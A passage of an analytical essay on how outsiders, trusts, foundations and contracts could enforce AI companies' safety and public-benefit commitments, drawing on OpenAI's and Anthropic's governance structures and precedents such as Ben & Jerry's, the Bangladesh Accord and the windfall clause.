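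But a court order can come too late. The MPower plaintiffs asked the Court of Chancery to speed up their case. The court refused two weeks after they sued and dismissed the case almost a year later. An AI developer could release several models in that time. A plaintiff who wanted to stop a release would need to learn of the board's decision before the release and persuade a judge that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

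The safe harbour also helped the lenders, Tilden Park and King Street. The plaintiffs had accused them of assisting the committee's breach, but the statute treated the directors as having met their duties, so there was no breach to assist. An investor or business partner who pressed an AI company to rush its safety tests could use the same defence. Section 144 gave MPower's directors further protection by shielding deals that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. Greco and Guarnera note that the section covers both PBCs and ordinary companies.

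OpenAI's stockholders might be able to avoid some of these obstacles. The company's agreement with California puts the mission-only rule for safety decisions into its certificate. A stockholder could argue that breaking this rule violates the certificate rather than the balancing requirement, so neither the 2% threshold nor the safe harbour applies. OpenAI would presumably reply that the rule only modifies the balancing requirement. No court has decided the question.

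### Naming other people who may sue

Most other states with a similar type of company follow the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template promoted by the nonprofit B Lab. It creates a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding and makes this the only way to sue over a failure to pursue the public benefit. These people may bring one:

- the company itself
- a director
- holders of at least 2% of a class of the company's shares
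- owners of at least 5% of its parent company
- anyone else whom the company's articles or bylaws name

The last category comes close to what Tallarita proposed. A company could name a safety research group, a consumer organisation or a university and give it standing to sue without selling it any shares. The group could specialise in the company's work and would not lose money if the share price fell.

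An outsider named in a company's bylaws as an enforcer would still lack a reward for suing, because the model legislation does not allow damages for failing to create a public benefit. The company could also remove the enforcer by amending its bylaws, unless it had required the enforcer's consent. A company has little to gain from inviting such suits unless customers or regulators reward it. Companies generally do not have to file their bylaws with the state, so it is hard to find out whether any company has named an outsider.

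A Delaware PBC cannot simply copy this clause, because Section 367 bars people who do not own enough stock from suing to enforce the balancing requirement. But a listed company could give outsiders the stock they need. A company worth $1 trillion could give ten independent groups $5 million of shares each, or 0.005% of its value in total. Each group would still have standing if the share price fell by 50%.

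Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to ABC News. If independent charities received and kept even a small part of that stock, they could sue to enforce the company's mission. But they would have to pay their own lawyers, and a charity that relied on the shares to fund its work would have a reason to protect the share price.

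## Trustees and foundations with power over the board

Stockholders can sue an AI company's directors only after the directors make a decision, and the judge will usually defer to it. A mission guardian is any trustee, foundation or board that can override investors for the sake of the mission, usually by choosing the directors. It has power before the directors decide. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely mainly on a guardian to hold them to their promises.

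A guardian can replace a director it no longer trusts without having to prove a breach to a judge, and it can act before the company releases a model. But that freedom also means a guardian that does nothing breaks no clear rule.

### The foundation above OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation's ordinary shares give it a 26% stake in the company. It also owns a special share, known as Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the board. Aguilar and Bracy both belong to the coalition that petitioned California over the restructuring.

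The foundation's stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to be lenient with the company. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion that it could have given away. Selling the stake would remove this conflict, but the foundation would gain nothing from the company's later growth.

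Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If they approve a risky release as directors of the company, they are unlikely to dismiss themselves for it as directors of the foundation. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the mission is better protected than under OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, may have another conflict because, according to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a big enough OpenAI customer to be profiled on OpenAI's website.

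The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Paul Christiano. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what the directors hear but doesn't share responsibility for their decisions.

The SSC's power to halt a release gives the foundation a less drastic option than replacing the board. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, but he did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost. His testimony therefore doesn't show whether the company would accept a long delay of a model it badly wanted to sell.

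The foundation and its committee have a clear right to act and a meaningful remedy, which most outside enforcers lack. Their access to information is weaker, because the SSC's part-time members depend on employees to tell them about problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, still did not mention the committee's power to require safety measures. An employee who read the framework would not learn that the committee could overrule the chief executive.

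Committee members also gain little by using their power. A member who blocks a release annoys colleagues and may never be able to show that the model was dangerous. Approving a release hurts a member's reputation only after an accident, when people ask who approved the model.

The company cannot dismiss the foundation's directors, but selling shares to the public, which OpenAI reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner, could change their position. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to confirm that the Class N stock and the SSC's contractual rights would survive the sale. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain the foundation's powers to investors. The coalition is worried that investors could lose money, but disclosure would also help the mission, because people who bought shares after a clear warning would have less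 reason to complain when the foundation used its powers.

### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its greatest power on 17 November 2023, when the for-profit business was still the nonprofit's subsidiary. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

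The board had no trouble with standing, proof or delay. A law firm later investigated the dismissal and found that the directors had acted within their discretion. But removing a chief executive helps the mission only if the company then operates more safely without him. The directors had to give way because the employees could move to Microsoft, where they would have built similar models under a board with no duty to put humanity first.

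*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the word "superstakeholders" for staff and suppliers with a stake in an AI company's profits. They have power because they can withhold something the company needs to operate. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft had this power even though neither could vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. The employees held a financial interest in the business, and some were about to sell part of it to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Microsoft had invested billions and supplied most of the company's computing power.

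Financial interests can therefore influence even a guardian that has no financial stake. Investors lose their votes, but people who want the company to grow can still pressure the guardian by threatening to leave the company or stop supplying it.

The employees probably had motives besides money. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had hardly explained why it dismissed him. A guardian that had published its reasons, or had said in advance what would lead it to dismiss a chief executive, might have kept more of the staff's support.

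### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 and added a second controlling body, made up of its founders, when it listed its shares. Its registration statement describes five classes of stock, which separate voting rights from financial rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
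| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share. The trust's Class T share never expires, but the Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public stockholders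 would then choose the three directors whom the trust does not.

**Choosing the trustees.** Anthropic picked the first five trustees, including Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees now elect their own successors and, according to loops, serve one-year terms. In October 2026, one of the five seats was empty, and the only original trustee left was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

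Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees mainly choose directors, so they do not need to test models themselves. But they have to recognise when a director is neglecting safety, which may require expert advice from outside the company. Letting trustees choose their successors protects them from everyone, including people who think they are doing a poor job.

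**Choosing the directors.** The trust can fill four of the board's seven seats, but it loses its majority if it leaves one of them empty. In early October 2026, its directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. The other three seats were full, so the board could split three against three. As loops points out, the rules in force before the listing let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, even though the board is supposed to supervise him.

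The listing also complicates the trust's power over the board, because one of the seats the trust fills comes with additional approval requirements (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). If the trust could freely fill only three of seven seats, it would need someone else's agreement to appoint a majority of the board.

The trust is known to have used its power only for ordinary appointments. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, to the board. His experience in a heavily regulated industry may well make the board more careful, but outsiders cannot tell whether his appointment has changed any decision about a model.

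**Decisions about models.** The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They have a direct say in one situation. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a senior safety officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if their main reason for proceeding is that other companies' models already create unavoidable risks, to which Anthropic's would add relatively little, both the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report. Sharma counts this as a real safeguard, but asks who makes sure the company gets the approvals before proceeding.

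This rule applies when a company's rivals have lowered their standards and the company is most tempted to follow. But it is a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a charter.

**Ending or changing the trust.** Anthropic said from the start that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders might overrule the trustees. Anthropic publicly filed the trust agreement with its registration statement in October 2026.

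The new share structure seems to change who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees do so together. Anthropic describes employees' Class E stock as voting on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI calls "specified protections". Both descriptions are consistent with Mowshowitz's reading but don't prove it. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

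If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors cannot remove the trust on their own, which protects it from a fund that wants faster profits. But the people who can remove it are much like the people who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $23 billion at the close of the first day's trading. Even after giving away the 80% they have pledged, each would keep almost $5 billion. Many employees own shares too. If the trust's directors stopped a profitable release, the people who could overrule the trust would lose money themselves.

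Some of those people may also care more about safety than any outside investor does. Needing both groups to agree also makes a hasty decision less likely. The override would be most dangerous when everyone at the company believed it had to win a race.

**Suing to enforce the trust.** Four kinds of people or bodies can go to court over the trust agreement, according to Sharma:

- the voting trustees
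- Anthropic itself
- the founders' company that holds the Class F share
- outside stockholders who together have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year

Outside stockholders must also keep their 10% until the case ends. That percentage excludes the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. If three-quarters of Anthropic's shares carried ordinary votes, a 10% holding would cost more than $110 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By contrast, $2 million of stock is enough to sue the directors for failing to balance profit and the mission. Nobody who first bought shares at the listing can qualify to enforce the trust before November 2027. Amazon and Google cannot use their Class N shares to qualify, because those shares have no ordinary votes.

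The other three are all insiders. A trustee who thought her colleagues were neglecting their duty could take them to court, which is useful if a trustee dissents. But the trust is meant to restrain the company and its founders, so they have more reason to sue it for doing too much than for doing too little.

**Paying for a pause.** A guardian's decision to delay a launch also depends on whether the company can afford it. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion, before the listing. If the commitments fell evenly over five years, 90 days of computing would cost about $40 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay its computing bills for more than nine months without any revenue, and delaying one model would not stop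 sales of the others.

A pause of that length would not bankrupt the company. The pressure would come from a falling share price, customers who moved to a rival, and employees whose shares lost value. A board could reduce some of that pressure by telling investors in advance that it might delay a launch, and by not tying executives' pay to release dates.

### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

The longest test of a mission guardian took place at the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an unusual subsidiary board whose independent directors would choose their own successors. The agreement gave this board primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever kept primary responsibility for finances and operations.

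For about two decades, Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disagreements in private. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Fried and Reiter describe the counterboycotts, divestment by several US states, intervention by an activist investor, and lawsuits that followed.

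In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the licensee, Avi Zinger, who could now sell Ben & Jerry's there permanently. The board thought this was a decision about the mission, while Unilever thought it was about operations. Both had a reasonable argument, because choosing where to sell a product is part of running a business and may also be a moral choice. OpenAI's restructuring agreements create a similar ambiguity by giving the SSC power over "safety and security" without defining the phrase.

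The board sued Unilever in federal court in New York that July and asked for an order to stop the transfer. Judge Andrew Carter refused in August because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The board feared that customers would associate Ben & Jerry's with political messages it opposed, but the judge considered this too speculative. The board had a contractual right and enough money to sue, but it could not get the remedy it wanted in time. During the case, it also accused Unilever of withholding board members' pay to pressure them.

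The two sides settled in December 2022. Zinger kept the business, and Unilever agreed to respect the board's responsibility for the social mission. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by stopping Ben & Jerry's from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza. The board later accused Unilever of removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive over the brand's political activism. Unilever denied breaking its obligations.

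Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, in 2025. That December, the new owner introduced a nine-year limit on the terms of Ben & Jerry's directors, which made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to continue. A company that can set the qualifications for directors can take away much of a board's independence, even if the board chooses its own members and seemed almost impossible to remove.

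### Can a guardian do too much?

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares press them to put profit first and they gain nothing by refusing. Fried and Reiter agree, but argue that guardians may also do too much. They argue that people who answer to nobody and bear none of the losses from their decisions can hurt both investors and the mission.

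Fried and Reiter's evidence is Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors wanted to stop certain sales but ended up making them permanent. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. At OpenAI, the directors nearly wiped out the value of the investors' stakes, then had to reinstate Altman and leave the board. Several researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

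Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees, an option they call a "kill switch". They wrote before the October 2026 filing. If the founders and employees now hold this power, they can still dismiss the trustees, but investors no longer have the protection that Fried and Reiter admired.

Anthropic's lawyers had defended a moderate version of guardianship before this criticism appeared. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) call the trust an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". Its trustees gained power over the board gradually. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* likewise describes the trustees as balancing the public's interests against those of stockholders. Supporters of OpenAI's arrangement can point out that its Safety and Security Committee has delayed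 models without causing a crisis.

The two failures are also weaker evidence than Fried and Reiter suggest. An independent review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety. People still dispute the board's motives, but if the review was right, the episode is better evidence about how to dismiss a chief executive than about how far to pursue a mission. Safety also may not have suffered when researchers left OpenAI, since some of them went on to work on it elsewhere.

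Unilever's losses had more than one cause. Its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which became public in January 2022, also angered investors. Ben & Jerry's directors got the opposite of what they wanted because Unilever overrode them. A guardian with more power might have achieved its aim, though it would also have harmed Unilever.

Two failures are also a tiny sample, and the sample leaves out unseen successes. When a guardian persuades a company to drop a harmful plan, the public doesn't hear about it, so most of what Ben & Jerry's board achieved in its first two decades may have stayed private.

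Fried and Reiter are more convincing when they say that independence alone does not make a guardian competent. But a kill switch is a remedy with a serious drawback, because trustees who can lose their positions for doing too much have another reason to do too little. Smaller powers may work better, because a guardian is more likely to use a power if using it does not put the whole company at risk. OpenAI's board nearly destroyed the company by dismissing its chief executive, but its safety committee could delay a model without causing a revolt. An AI company could give its guardian the right to impose a 60-day pause, order an outside safety test or publish a dissent.

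### Purpose trusts and veto shares

Other companies have tried to solve the problem of a guardian who answers to nobody, and one solution comes from trust law. English judges long refused to enforce most private trusts that served a purpose rather than a person, because nobody could complain if the trustee ignored the purpose. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), the judge wrote that "there must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". Charitable trusts were exempt because a public official could enforce them.

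Modern purpose trusts meet this objection by giving someone the job of enforcement. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, lets the trust's founder name an enforcer, and a court can appoint one if the founder does not. Jersey, a British island with a large trust industry, requires any trust for a non-charitable purpose to provide for an enforcer, who has a duty to enforce the purpose and cannot also be a trustee.

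Anthropic's LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its enforcers are the insiders and very large stockholders described above. A purpose trust therefore doesn't guarantee an outside enforcer. For example, the founding family of the clothing company Patagonia transferred all the company's voting stock to a purpose trust in 2022, but family members and their advisers oversee the trust.

Anthropic could have added a safety research institute or a university to its list of enforcers. The institution would have the legal right to demand that trustees fill a vacant seat or explain why they approved a risk report. It would need access to the trust's records and a budget that neither the company nor the trustees could cut. Its task would be to make the trustees do their job, so it would not have to judge every model itself.

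A veto share lets an outside foundation block only specified decisions and pays it little or no profit. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave such a share to the Purpose Foundation in 2018. The foundation has 1% of the votes and can block a sale of the company or a change that would let its owners take out the profits. The people who run Ecosia make all other decisions.

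These limits make the veto easy to enforce. A foundation can tell without engineers whether someone is trying to sell the company. The limits also leave the foundation little room to overreach. But a veto over sales and charter changes would not stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous model, so it works better for keeping the other protections in place than for replacing them.

Veto shares can survive a stock-market listing. When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, it gave a single "founders share" to a separate company whose directors protect Reuters' independence and freedom from bias. The share can outvote all the others if someone tries to take control of Reuters or weaken the protections. People from outside the company, including judges from the European Court of Human Rights, have helped nominate those directors, so the directors do not simply choose their friends.

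The founders share did not prevent a change of control. Reuters' rules were meant to stop anyone from owning 15% or more of the company. When the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters in 2007, the directors agreed to let the Thomson family's holding company own about 53% of the combined business. They got the family to promise to support Reuters' principles, and they kept the founders share. They may have been right that a larger company would protect the news agency better, but their decision shows that a veto holder can waive a clear limit when a deal looks attractive enough.

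Anthropic could use a similar share to protect the LTBT. If no one could weaken or dissolve the trust without an outside foundation's consent, the founders and employees could not remove the trust during a dispute over a release. The foundation would need a narrow instruction, such as to refuse any change while the trustees were reviewing a model. It would also need directors who were not chosen by Anthropic or its trustees.

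## Contracts that give outside groups a right to sue or arbitrate

A company can also sign a contract that lets a group with no board seat and no shares take it to court or arbitration for breaking a particular promise. Ben & Jerry's directors sued Unilever under such a contract, but a union, a university or a neighbourhood association can hold the same kind of right. The parties decide who may enforce the promise, what counts as a breach and who pays for the case, so they can fill many of the gaps in charity law and company law.

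### How an outsider gets the right

The simplest method is a direct contract between the company and the group. American courts generally refuse to enforce a bare promise, so the group has to give something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The group might agree to keep engineers on call, protect the company's secrets or withdraw its opposition to a project.

Two parties can also sign a contract that a third party can enforce. An AI company could promise a large customer that outsiders will test every new model, and the two could agree that a named research institute may sue if the company skips a test. The institute would be an intended third-party beneficiary. People who just happen to gain from a contract are incidental beneficiaries and cannot sue.

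California's Supreme Court set out its test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). An outsider who wants to sue must show that:

- the outsider would in fact benefit from the contract
- a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit
- letting the outsider sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations

The plaintiff had sued her employer's payroll company over unpaid wages. She lost because the employer had hired the company to make its own work easier, not to benefit its employees. Delaware's test is similar but also requires that the parties meant the benefit as a gift or as payment of an existing obligation.

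A contract to benefit all of humanity would not give any particular person a right to sue. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), poor residents of East Los Angeles sued businesses that had taken federal money and promised to train and hire them, but had not provided the jobs. California's Supreme Court rejected their claim, partly because the government had meant to help the whole neighbourhood and had left disputes to its own officials. A company that wants outsiders to be able to sue should therefore name them in the contract and state that they have that right.

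### What the outsider can win

The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum that puts the victim where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. If an AI company skips a safety test it promised a research institute, the untested model endangers people who didn't sign the contract, but the institute itself loses almost nothing, so a judge might award it only a dollar.

The parties can agree in advance on the damages for a breach, but judges enforce the sum only if it was a reasonable estimate of the harm. If it was meant to frighten the company into compliance, they treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. In California, the company would have to show that the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed. That would be easy if the company had promised $2.5 billion, the amount needed to deter the early release in the earlier example, to an institute with a $10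 million budget. The institute could reply that the sum estimated the harm to the public, but judges normally look at the loss to the party that is suing.

The penalty rule therefore rules out the large fine that the economic theory of deterrence relies on. An outsider needs an order for specific performance, which makes the company do what it promised. Judges grant one when money would be an inadequate remedy, which is easy to show for a safety test. But they need terms precise enough to tell whether the company has obeyed. They also avoid orders they would have to supervise constantly, and they will not force people to work together. A judge could readily order a company not to release a model until a tester has delivered a report, but an order to "cooperate fully with the tester" would lead to repeated disputes over what counts as cooperation.

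Many contracts send disputes to arbitrators, private judges chosen by the parties. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitrators' decisions under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention. Arbitrators can have technical expertise, protect trade secrets and rule within days if the contract requires it. But they usually work in private, so other possible enforcers may never see the evidence.

### How the right can disappear

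The parties to a contract can usually change it. California lets a third-party beneficiary enforce a contract only until the parties cancel it. American courts generally protect beneficiaries from such changes once they have sued, relied on the promise or accepted it at a party's request, but members of the public whom the contract doesn't name rarely do any of these.

OpenAI and Microsoft were able to drop a contract clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that might have benefited the public, because the public had no right to enforce it. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that this left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that was best for humanity. The exclusion ended with the October 2025 restructuring. Willison (2026), a programmer who traced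 the clause's history, thought the last of it had gone by 27 April 2026.

A contract can also expire, and if it has no end date, a court may let either side leave after reasonable notice. A company might move the work to an affiliate that never signed. Directors could argue that their predecessors had no power to give away so much control. Delaware reduced this last risk in 2024 by expressly allowing a company to promise a stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will get someone's consent first. An AI company could therefore sell its outside enforcer a share before signing.

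### Unions against clothing brands

The best precedent comes from the clothing industry. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza factory building in Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later, unions and global brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding five-year contract. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) reports that more than 200 companies eventually joined. Levine was the tribunal's secretary in the cases that followed.

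Each brand had to make its suppliers accept safety checks, which were stricter for suppliers from which it bought more:

| Suppliers | What the brand had to make them accept |
|---|---|
| Those making at least 30% of the brand's Bangladeshi output | Inspection, repairs and fire-safety training |
| Other major suppliers, bringing the total to at least 65% | Inspection and repairs |
| Occasional suppliers | A limited first inspection for serious dangers |

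An independent safety inspector directed the inspections and decided which repairs each factory needed. Brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs, and had to agree to prices high enough for the suppliers to afford the work. The Accord published the inspection reports and the names of factories that fell behind. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year towards running the scheme.

A committee of unions and brands, chaired by the International Labour Organization, heard disputes first, and either side could then go to arbitration. In July and October 2016, two union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands. The federations said the brands' suppliers had missed repair deadlines and that the brands had not made the repairs affordable.

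Poor drafting slowed the start of the cases. The Accord did not say who would choose the presiding arbitrator if the parties disagreed, and neither did the model law it cited. The post stayed empty until February 2017. In September 2017, 14 months after the first case began, the tribunal rejected the brands' objection to hearing the claims.

Both brands settled once their cases reached the evidence stage. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) records that the tribunal told both sides to hand over documents by 21 November 2017. Two days later, one brand and the unions suspended their case to negotiate, and they settled in December. The other brand settled on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their reply, according to the unions' lawyers at Covington (2018). A hearing was due in March. The timing suggests that the brands feared disclosure or a public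 loss, though they may have seen that their cases were weak.

The second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Of this, $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 each, and $300,000 went to the unions' fund for workers. The settlement kept the brand's name secret. The unions had deposited €150,000 towards the tribunal's costs in the two cases and also paid for lawyers and experts. Most of the settlement money paid for repairs the brand had promised, so it helped the people the Accord was meant to protect, but the case ended without a ruling that another union could cite.

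**Results.** By late 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the dangers found in its first inspections. A rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, reported 93% at its smaller group of factories. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies had set up the Alliance without giving unions a right to arbitrate. Both schemes made brands stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and day to day this threat probably did more than arbitration to get repairs made. The Alliance may also have worked harder because people could compare it with the Accord.

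The economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared Bangladeshi garment workers with workers in other industries before and after the Rana Plaza collapse. They found that garment workers' conditions improved by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. Their estimate covers everything that changed after the collapse, including both schemes and a higher minimum wage, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the unions' right to arbitrate.

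The Accord's precise terms also left a gap. Its inspectors checked buildings, wiring and fire safety, but not boilers, and in July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, killing 13 people. Similarly, an AI company that promised to test whether its models could help with biological weapons could keep its promise and miss a different danger.

The unions' rights also ended with each agreement. Brands had to sign again in 2018 and 2021 to renew them, and some did not. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* reports that a later version added a streamlined arbitration process but made it optional.

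### Neighbourhood groups against developers

In the United States, local groups sometimes sign community benefits agreements with property developers. The developer promises jobs, parks or cheap housing, and the groups promise not to oppose the project while it seeks public approval or subsidies. That promise is the groups' consideration, and the developer negotiates because it needs the approval.

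A well-known agreement covered a hotel and entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles. In 2001 about 30 local groups and unions obtained these promises from the developer:

- at least $1 million for parks
- $25,000 a year for five years towards residents' parking permits
- a target of living wages for 70% of the permanent jobs
- early notice of vacancies for local people, with a target of half the hires
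- 20% of new homes at affordable prices

The terms also became part of the developer's agreement with the city, so the city could enforce them too. The groups enforced their own agreement mainly through regular meetings with the developer, backed by their right to sue. Leland Saito and Jonathan Truong, who studied the results in 2015, found that the developer had largely met its obligations. Anyone could check whether the developer had made a payment for a park. The hiring target was harder to enforce, but the groups could at least check whether employers had sent out notices of vacancies.

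The agreement for Atlantic Yards, a plan for an arena and 16 towers in Brooklyn, worked badly. Eight groups signed it in 2005, and several took money from the developer, Forest City Ratner. The developer never hired the independent monitor that the agreement called for, and the groups that could have complained depended on the developer. The arena opened in 2012, years before the first of the project's 2,250 affordable homes.

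Other neighbourhood groups then threatened to sue under fair-housing law. In 2014 they won a deadline of May 2025 for all the affordable homes, with damages of $2,000 a month for each missing one. When the deadline passed, 876 homes were missing and the damages came to about $1.75 million a month. The promise was easy to check, but only a state agency could collect the damages. The agency wanted the project finished more than it wanted the money, so it chose to negotiate over the project's future instead.

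### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The share would rise with a company's annual profits, measured against the output of the world economy.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
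| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion.

A company with a 1% chance of such profits would have faced an expected cost of about $649 million in 2019, after discounting at 10% a year. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could lawfully accept this because judges assess a corporate gift by its likely cost when the directors approve it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were cheap at the time and later earned him more than $5.3 billion.

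The proposal raised the concern that companies would evade the clause through loopholes or accounting, but it left monitoring, enforcement and the choice of enforcer to later work. The best candidates for enforcer are the charities that would distribute the money. If the company signed a contract with them, they would have a strong incentive to sue. They could also sue for a definite debt, so the penalty rule would not apply and they would not need a special order. But a charity might accept $50 billion at once rather than fight for $488 billion, so the contract would need several recipients and an independent check on settlements.

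Other companies that signed the clause could be a second group of enforcers, because they would want their competitors to pay and they understand the industry's accounts. Either group would need the right to audit the company, because it could move profits to an affiliate or spend them on data centres before they counted under the clause.

The 1% band would help enforcers find out early whether a company meant to pay. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the band starts at about $120 billion of profit. A company that earned $200 billion would owe 1% of the excess, or $800 million. If it refused, the charities could sue while it was still small enough for a court to control. A company that earned a tenth of the world's income might ignore a judgment, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause alone "probably cannot solve" deliberate defiance.

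Even with perfect enforcement, the clause would cover only profit sharing, so a company could pay in full and still release a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a bolder promise about safety in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. It feared a race to AGI with no time for precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

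No rival could enforce this promise, because OpenAI made it to the world at large and received nothing for it. The attorneys general have a better claim. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware approved the 2025 restructuring on the condition that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company only to publish the Charter, which it describes as containing those principles. Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

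An attorney general who sued would have to prove that the other project was safety-conscious, shared the right values, was close to AGI, and was ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI could dispute every point. Sam Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, which would mean that nobody else was ahead. A judge would also hesitate to order hundreds of engineers to help a competitor. And a contract with a rival to stop competing could break antitrust law, which normally forbids such deals.

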